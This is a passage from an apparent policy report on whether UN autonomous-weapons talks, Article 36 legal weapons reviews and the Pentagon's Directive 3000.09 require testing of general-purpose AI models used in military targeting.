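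Statutory definitions therefore did not cause the gap in testing, but they help to preserve it, because a safety team with limited staff will do the assessments a regulator expects before the ones nobody has requested. The experience with manipulation suggests that adding conventional weapons to a mandatory list would probably produce thresholds and tests fairly quickly, but that the first tests might not be very good. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic called its manipulation result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

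## Why do UN talks on autonomous weapons not reach general-purpose models?

Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act leaves military AI to international law. The most advanced international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States discuss these systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

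In September 2026, an expert group under the Convention agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The definition covers weapons and the components that work with them, so it does not cover a general-purpose model on its own.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Convention exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty sets out the framework, and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Because a general-purpose model is not a weapon, a protocol on such models would not fit well with the other five.

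The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and notes that the parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003. His newsletter favours a treaty, but states that oppose a treaty value the consensus rule because it protects them from being outvoted.

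The talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly:

- **2013:** The parties agreed to hold informal meetings on the subject, which began in 2014.
- **2016:** They decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It replaced the informal meetings in 2017.
- **2019:** The group agreed on 11 guiding principles, among them that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.
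- **2023:** The parties told the group to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether that would be a treaty or something weaker.
- **November 2024:** The group provisionally agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported.
- **4 September 2026:** The group adopted its final report, after 30 days of formal meetings in three years.
- **16 to 21 November 2026:** A Review Conference of all the parties decided what to do next.

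### What the definition requires

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition from paragraph 25 of the final report. A lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

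There must therefore be a weapon. Model weights on a server are not a weapon, and neither is a program that drafts strike plans.

The combination must also engage (attack) the target. A system that only marks vehicles in a photograph does not attack them. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the similar example of a computer vision system that draws its human operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them by itself. The page classes this as assistance to the operator.

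Finally, the combination must be able to do all this without its operator intervening. This leaves out decision-support systems, which inform or recommend military decisions but do not themselves apply force. If software ranks 50 targets and an officer decides which to strike, a human has intervened. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), specified that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because a person set its target parameters in advance. Telling a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley would not count as intervening in the attack.

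A developer's training run has no weapon, target or operator, so nothing in the definition of an autonomous weapon would lead anyone to examine it, even if the resulting model were very good at finding tanks.

### When a model might count as a component

The phrase "operating together" could bring some models into scope. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. EJIL: Talk! illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could be said to operate together.

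The expert group's chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because modern forces connect sensors, analytical software and weapons in networks whose parts change roles during an operation. The definition also depends on what a combination is capable of. Read literally, it could include software that is merely able to contribute to an autonomous attack. Some states might then have to conduct a weapons review of software that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

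On this reading, a general-purpose model that analysed drone footage for an autonomous weapon could count as part of the weapon. This exception applies only after someone has built the network or at least planned it. It would not cover a model that helped design a weapon but had no part in operating it. If the drone team in Anthropic's account finished its swarm, the drones might meet the definition, with their small onboard model as a component, but Claude would not be operating together with them.

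### Two tiers of rules, and who has to test

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In September 2026, France told other states that the final report confirms this structure, according to a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

In its first tier, the December 2025 draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits using one when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. The second tier covers other autonomous weapons and calls for human judgement and control suited to the context. For example, commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the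 number of attacks, and would be able to deactivate the weapon in time.

Much of the prohibited tier restates existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed stricter rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These would have banned autonomous weapons that target people and limited the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change use quickly. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone reaches it. Both proposals concern what a weapon may attack, so neither would have extended the rules to the models behind it.

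The December draft says that states "should" test and evaluate autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operations. They should also review the legality of new weapons, and of changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for targeting functions that are adequately predictable and reliable.

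The group dropped some of this detail in the last week of talks in September. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France listed the technical characteristics of tests and legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects still missing. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. The omission of reviews for modified systems matters more for general-purpose models than for most military software, because developers release new versions every few months. Updating the model inside a weapon could change how the weapon chooses its targets.

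The chair said the final text keeps a range of measures to reduce risk, based on the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. Panama pointed out that none of the elements is binding.

The draft's testing measures are addressed to states. A defence ministry could pass the work on to a supplier in a contract, but the text itself would place no obligations on developers. The draft restates that the law of war applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, so an armed group would have to obey the prohibitions on use, but the testing measures do not mention armed groups.

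The tests are also narrower than a capability assessment. They show whether a particular weapon behaves as its users expect in the conditions they expect. A drone could pass them all without anyone learning how much the model inside it could help an untrained person build another drone.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the end of the expert group's last session, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, more than half of all parties. The project also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a legally binding instrument in general.

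On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution urging the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The parties had two main proposals to consider. A group of seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period.

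Russia had set out its objections in September. It held that existing international law fully applies to weapons with AI, saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Løvold reported that both governments preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. Austria replied that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing, while China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

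The conference began badly on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. By midweek 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign coalition behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then weakened:

1. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the working parts of the draft mandate in square brackets, which mark disputed words. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
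2. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It later became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate".
4. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

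The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The parties had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one of them can still block its adoption.

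The wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and whether it will ban anything. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni said the process should work out which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can regulate. The definition could change too, because the expert group offered its text without prejudice to later discussions.

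But even if the treaty's supporters had won, the talks would not have covered general-purpose models. Every version of the mandate that Løvold describes concerned autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how strongly to regulate these weapons, and nobody's position depended on testing the models that might go into them.

### The General Assembly's wider work

All UN members can vote in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind states. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The next passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, urged the expert group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations".

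In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage in the life of military AI. It is not limited to weapons, so it also covers decision-support software. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that recent UN discussions have added a new forum on military uses of AI. These discussions could in principle consider what a general-purpose model contributes to an army, but the resolution creates no enforceable duty to test one.

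Two other UN bodies deal with AI in general, but both are limited to the non-military domain. The General Assembly created them in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. One is a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a global dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern it. The panel is the UN body best suited to study what general-purpose models can do, but assessing how well they plan air strikes would be outside its mandate.

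Help for an armed group is harder to classify as military or non-military. One could argue that a bombing by a few untrained people is a matter for the police, and so within the panel's mandate. But evidence that a model could help them would also be relevant to military uses, because a model that can explain a guidance system to a terrorist can explain it to a soldier. The UN has divided the subject by purpose, much as the EU did in Article 2(3), but a general-purpose model has both military and non-military uses.

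### Why states have kept the talks narrow

States struggled to agree even when the talks covered only weapons. The United States said the group had long been unable to settle on a definition, partly because the technology was changing quickly and partly because states feared covering too much or too little. South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major military powers in the talks. Adding general-purpose models would give every country with an AI industry a new reason to object, and under the consensus rule a single objection is enough to block an agreement.

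Verification is another difficulty. The same drone might wait for a human's approval under one software setting and attack by itself under another, so an inspector examining it could not be sure how an army used it. Model weights would be even harder to track, because anyone who has them can copy them. These problems are a good argument against an international ban on military uses of models, but a weaker one against a duty to test, because a regulator could examine a developer's results before release without inspecting any army.

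India asked that any future rules not impede legitimate research or the peaceful use of new technologies, and warned against stigmatising them. A treaty that restricted image recognition or drone coordination as such could do considerable damage to civilian work. A test would do much less damage, although a small laboratory might struggle to pay for it.

Critics object that the talks concentrate on the final step of an attack while AI is spreading through the earlier ones. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said after the conference that armies were already deploying AI "in the targeting cycle". Software may collect the images, pick out the vehicles, rank them and propose a time to strike, and still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because an officer gives the final approval. Such a system differs little from an autonomous weapon if the officer lacks the time or information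 to disagree.

The critics are right about the boundary. It depends on who takes the final step, which is a poor measure of how much a model contributed. Defenders of the narrow scope can still reply that the law of war applies to the officer's attack in any case, and that a definition covering everything that informs a strike would include weather stations. Even if the talks were extended to decision-support systems, they would mostly add rules for armies, and a developer whose chatbot helps a stranger plan a bombing would still have no duty under them.

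### The example model

Whether the example model counts as part of an autonomous weapon depends on what someone connects it to, as these uses show.

| Use | Within the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst asks form (a), the public service, to find vehicles in a photograph | No | There is no weapon |
| Form (b), the ministry's version, proposes a strike that an officer approves | No | A human intervenes |
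| Form (b) chooses targets for armed drones and directs the attack alone | Yes, as a component | The combination can kill without an operator's intervention |
| An armed group uses form (c), the downloadable weights, to write code for a drone's small onboard model | The drone perhaps, the example model no | The example model does not operate together with the weapon |
| The group connects form (c) to armed drones that attack without an operator | Yes, as a component | The combination can kill without an operator's intervention |

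The expert group's draft would give a state a reason to test only in the third use. The ministry should then check how the drones and the model work together, including whether they find the right vehicles. The draft would give it no reason to test the strike plans that the same model writes for its officers. In the last case, the weapon meets the definition, but no state is developing or using it, and the group behind it is unlikely to test it for anyone else's benefit.

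## Does a legal weapons review catch a general-purpose model?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already requires most states to check new weapons before using them. The EU's AI Act leaves military AI to international law, and Article 36 is the closest thing in that law to a test before use. It can cover a general-purpose model, but only once a state considers using the model in warfare, and only for the use the state has in mind.

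### What Article 36 requires

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to judge new weapons. The idea won little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The treaty instead requires each state to review its own weapons.

The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using the item would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), "study" includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, and "acquisition" includes buying a finished product. The buyer cannot rely on the seller's legal opinion or on another state's review.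 Reviewers must apply every rule of international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war.

Article 36 does not require anyone to judge whether the item is effective, ethical or good value. Reviewers of a system that finds tanks therefore need to know how well it works only where that affects whether using it would be lawful.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Pentagon policy still requires a legal review of the weapons and weapon systems the department acquires, and the department has separate rules for autonomous weapons. Israel is not a party either, but it also conducts reviews. The ICRC argues that all states must review new weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige them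 to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan agrees only in part. He thinks the Conventions require a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not while a state is still studying it.

Far fewer states seem to conduct reviews than have a duty to. Buchan still relies on a count of fewer than 20 states from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) found that the vast majority of states had no procedure, and the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* mentions "only a few countries" with formal ones. These figures are old, and states often keep reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Some governments have become more open. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that officials presented their national procedures to one another at a meeting in Geneva in March 2025.

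### How a review works

The treaty prescribes no method. A standing committee can conduct the review, and so can a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Reviewers would normally take these steps:

1. **Classify the item.** They decide whether it is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new.
2. **Fix its normal or expected use.** They do not have to consider every possible misuse.
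3. **Check for prohibitions.** Treaties ban some weapons by name, such as blinding lasers. General rules ban weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering.
4. **Check distinction and proportionality.** Forces must direct attacks only at military targets, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders make these judgements in each attack, but reviewers consider whether the item would make them harder.
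5. **Set conditions.** Reviewers can approve an item for some circumstances only. If no conditions would make its use lawful, the state may not field it.

Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

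Step 2 leaves out much of what a capability assessment would cover. An army's lawyers review the army's own use of a model, so they have no reason to ask about misuse by others, such as how much the model could help an armed group build a rocket.

### Is a language model a "means or method of warfare"?

A weapon is an instrument that can carry out an attack, so a chatbot that recommends a target is not a weapon. Software can still count as part of a weapon system if it is integral to that system. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a review of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor, and the same reasoning would apply to a model that steered the missile.

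Decision-support systems are harder to classify because people still decide whether to attack. Under a common definition, equipment that is not itself a weapon still counts as a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan applies this definition to three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected militants as potential targets, Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. He considers all three means of warfare because they inform targeting, even though officers make the final decisions. He would not count software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

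The ICRC reaches a similar result in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It says states must review a decision-support system if it forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which forces are expected to use one. It also recommends that states consider reviewing every decision-support system involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. The ICRC treats AI that influences how forces use weapons as a "method" of warfare, while Buchan would call it a "means", but Article 36 covers both.

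On the narrower reading, only weapons and weapon systems need a review. Lawyers once commonly treated "means" as another word for weapons, and the United States still does not review means and methods more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components that directly injure people or damage property. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes reports that American forces in the 2026 campaign against Iran used Claude within the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Buchan's definition would make that combination a means of warfare. Under the Army's definition, it would not be part of a weapon system, so American policy would not require a review on that basis.

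The broader reading fits the treaty better. Article 36 lists weapons, means and methods separately, and "means" would add nothing if it referred only to weapons. But the narrower reading is more practical, because almost everything an army owns affects its ability to attack, and lawyers cannot review it all. The word "direct" is supposed to set the limit, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant. An intelligence officer might use the same model to translate a newspaper and to rank suspected command posts.

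Looking at each task separately solves much of this problem. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) point out that software for planning vehicle maintenance is unlikely to raise questions under the law of war, while software that nominates targets almost certainly will. Goussac and Liivoja likewise advise states to look at whether international law regulates what the system does, rather than argue too long over definitions. Under this approach, ranking command posts would need a review, but translating a newspaper would not.

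### Why general-purpose models strain the procedure

Reviews are usually part of developing or buying equipment. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that software made for civilians needs a review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. But an army may buy a chatbot for paperwork and only later find that its staff are using it to choose targets. On the broader reading, the army has then adopted a new means of warfare without a new contract or any change to the software, so nothing prompts a review unless somebody tells the lawyers.

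Even when reviewers know the intended use, they may not be able to predict how the model will behave, because its answers depend on the wording of a request, the documents an analyst supplies and the model's standing instructions. Anthropic's refusal tests, for example, gave different results with and without such instructions. Reviewers therefore need to examine the whole system that officers will use, since results for the model alone may not apply to that system. They also need to be cautious about good results. Buchan warns that a system may distinguish combatants from civilians in every test for reasons nobody can explain, so its success may be partly luck. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another.

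Developers have much of the information that could help a weapons review, such as what data they trained the model on and how it failed in testing. But Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary rights can stop them from sharing it with governments. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) doubt that industry can do the legal work itself, and they urge states to verify suppliers' claims through independent tests and to demand the relevant information in their contracts. The websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anthropic, Palantir and BAE Systems barely mention the law of war.

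Governments are partly to blame for this. Sari and Evans note that the British defence ministry's main guidance on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law. A company that follows the guidance may build a system and learn only at the weapons review that the system raises serious legal problems. The ministry would then have to pay for a redesign or risk breaking the law.

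Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it properly, which leaves legal reviewers without the information they need. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place. Better tests would not remove every problem. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, because the main problem was how the army used them. The systems could produce so many targets that officers had trouble complying with the law. A reviewer could limit how many targets an officer handles per hour, but the limit would work only if commanders enforced it during a war.

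### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and a modified one can count as new. Nobody has settled how large the modification must be. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) has the strictest wording and, as Buchan quotes it, calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. A Belgian officer whose views the ICRC published in 2016 said Belgium reviews weapons again when a modification alters their function. For decision-support systems, the ICRC wants an updated review whenever forces use the system in a new way or a modification changes its function or effects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert handbook on international law in cyberspace, separates "significant" changes from minor ones that do not affect operations.

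Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives, but Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. He would require one if an army modified its network-defence software to attack enemy networks, but not if engineers made an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel.

Most model updates fall between these examples. A new version may have the same name and the same job but be better at reading satellite images and worse at flagging uncertainty. Its developer may not know about the second change, because nobody tested for it. Under the British standard, almost every new version would need a review, since developers release new versions to change what a model can do. Under the material-change standard, the ministry has to test the new version to find out what changed before it can decide whether a review is necessary.

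A ministry could approve one version of the model and repeat a fixed set of tests before installing the next. The ICRC already recommends that developers re-test a decision-support system after changes to its function, effects or intended use. A ministry that runs the model on its own computers can delay an update until its lawyers have seen the results. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the ministry needs a contract that lets it do the same.

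Updates can come even faster in wartime. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) reports that they discussed, among other problems, how reviews could stay effective when forces update systems continuously and development is spread among many groups.

### The example model

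Suppose form (b), the version of the example model made for a defence ministry, goes to a state that is party to the Protocol and accepts the ICRC's reading. The ministry is paying for military fine-tuning, which counts as study or development, so the review should begin before delivery.

Finding vehicles and proposing strikes both contribute to targeting, so the system needs a review for these tasks. When the model writes code for drones, however, it is a tool for making a weapon. The ministry must review the finished drones, and Buchan considers attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones to be a method of warfare in their own right. But that review would cover the drones and their software, not how much the model had helped the programmers.

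In its statement of expected use, the ministry says that analysts will search drone footage of open country for military vehicles, the model will then propose strikes, and an officer will decide on each one.

**Prohibitions.** Vestner and Borgesano point out that no treaty bans AI systems as such, so this step would probably be quick unless the strike plans relied on a banned weapon.

**Distinction and proportionality.** Reviewers need evidence of how often the model mistakes a bus or an ambulance for an army lorry, whether it does worse at dusk or in snow, and whether its strike plans take account of nearby civilians. They would also need tests with real officers, because the ICRC says reviews must consider automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses a faster system that leaves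 its officers too little time to check targets, it cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

The reviewers might approve one version of the system, with fixed standing instructions, for use on daytime footage of open country. They could also set a minimum time for checking each target and forbid use in towns until the ministry had tested the system there.

On this reading, Article 36 gives the ministry a strong reason to test two of the model's three military abilities. The results would probably be secret and would cover only the approved use. On the narrower reading, the ministry could skip the review unless it made the model part of a weapon system.

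The developer of form (a), the public service, does not have to conduct a weapons review. The law of war applies primarily to states, and Sari and Evans confirm that companies have no duty to make their products comply with it. If an army started choosing targets with the service, its state would have to conduct the review. Buchan concludes that when a company makes weapons for the open market, the state where it operates must review a weapon once that state examines it, for example before granting an export licence. A government would not normally examine a public chatbot as a weapon just because a customer might use it to plan an attack.

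Publishing form (c), the downloadable weights, doesn't trigger a review either. A foreign army that adopts the weights for targeting must review that use if its state is a party. Its lawyers would have one advantage over lawyers reviewing a hosted service, because downloaded weights stay the same until the army changes them. But the army has no contract with the developer that would let it demand training records or test results. Article 36 binds only states, so an armed group that downloads the same weights has no duty to review the model before using it.

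## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

The United States has not joined the treaty that contains Article 36. Its main rules for autonomous weapons come from an internal Pentagon policy, DoD Directive 3000.09. The directive requires realistic tests of weapons that do some of the work of finding and attacking targets, and requires senior officials to review most fully autonomous weapons twice. It covers a general-purpose model that is part of a weapon system, but probably not one that only advises a commander.

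The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the whole department and covers weapons from design to use in battle. It is not a statute, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon system that can choose and attack targets by itself is autonomous, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A ship's air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor intervenes is therefore autonomous.

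A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones, determine when to fire and steer itself to the target.

The 2023 text defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone sent to attack any tank in a valley is therefore autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text.

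Some cases are still unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for each tank separately, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected.

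The classification also depends partly on the Pentagon's intentions. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and attack targets, but a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon *intends* it to attack only what an operator has chosen. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate autonomously and are classified as semi-autonomous only because of the rules for using them. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. Changing the operating rules could make such a drone count as autonomous even if its software stayed the same.

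### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires the design of both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but it does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles has seconds to react, while a commander planning a raid may have days.

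The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, stressed that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The same is true of the 2023 text. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe American practice, but not the directive, which sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

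The directive does set some firmer limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unlimited in time and geography.

### What the directive excludes

The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities";
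- unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones without weapons;
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually;
- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

The cyber exclusion is broad because it makes no exception for destructive capabilities. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid and shut it down without human direction would be outside the directive, even though the directive otherwise covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force.

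The last exclusion matters most for general-purpose models. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's military dictionary and does not specify how closely software must be connected to a weapon to count as part of a weapon system.

### The two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding, which means making them available for operational use. The people and the evidence differ:

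| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the actual controls, training and tactics show that it works |
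| Preventing unintended attacks | The design limits the time and area of attacks and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results of those tests, including proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

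Formal development starts fairly late, after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, so earlier scientific and technical work needs no senior approval. Fielding does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The armed forces can therefore learn a good deal about an autonomous weapon before any senior official has to approve it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews:

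- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

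The 2023 revision widened the exemptions for defence. The old text required people to be with a supervised weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre notes that the Pentagon can now put such a weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval. He adds that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls this an escape clause. Under the 2012 text, the reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of them can request it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, so a weapon that skips the senior reviews should still be tested.

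### Testing and retesting

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon acquires them. Developers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that the weapon does what its users need. Operational tests must be realistic and include an adaptive opponent. A test of a drone that recognises tanks, for example, could include an enemy that uses decoys, nets and smoke after seeing the first attacks. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, check resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that any AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

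These duties are demanding, but they allow for some faults. The older text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission.

After the first operational tests, changes to a weapon require appropriate retesting to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode for flying without a radio link, testers must examine its behaviour in that state. A change in how it moves between states may require another test of the whole system. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether new surroundings require more testing.

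The directive requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval does not cover them. If a weapon relied on a general-purpose model, every new version of the model would need some retesting, but only a substantially different one would go back to the senior officials. The Pentagon might have to test the new version to find out how different it was, as with weapons reviews under Article 36.

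### How the Pentagon has used the directive

Outsiders know very little about the senior reviews. When the Pentagon published the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the department as a transparent global leader. Soon afterward, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the process. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would have to go through it. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as still "largely unforthcoming".

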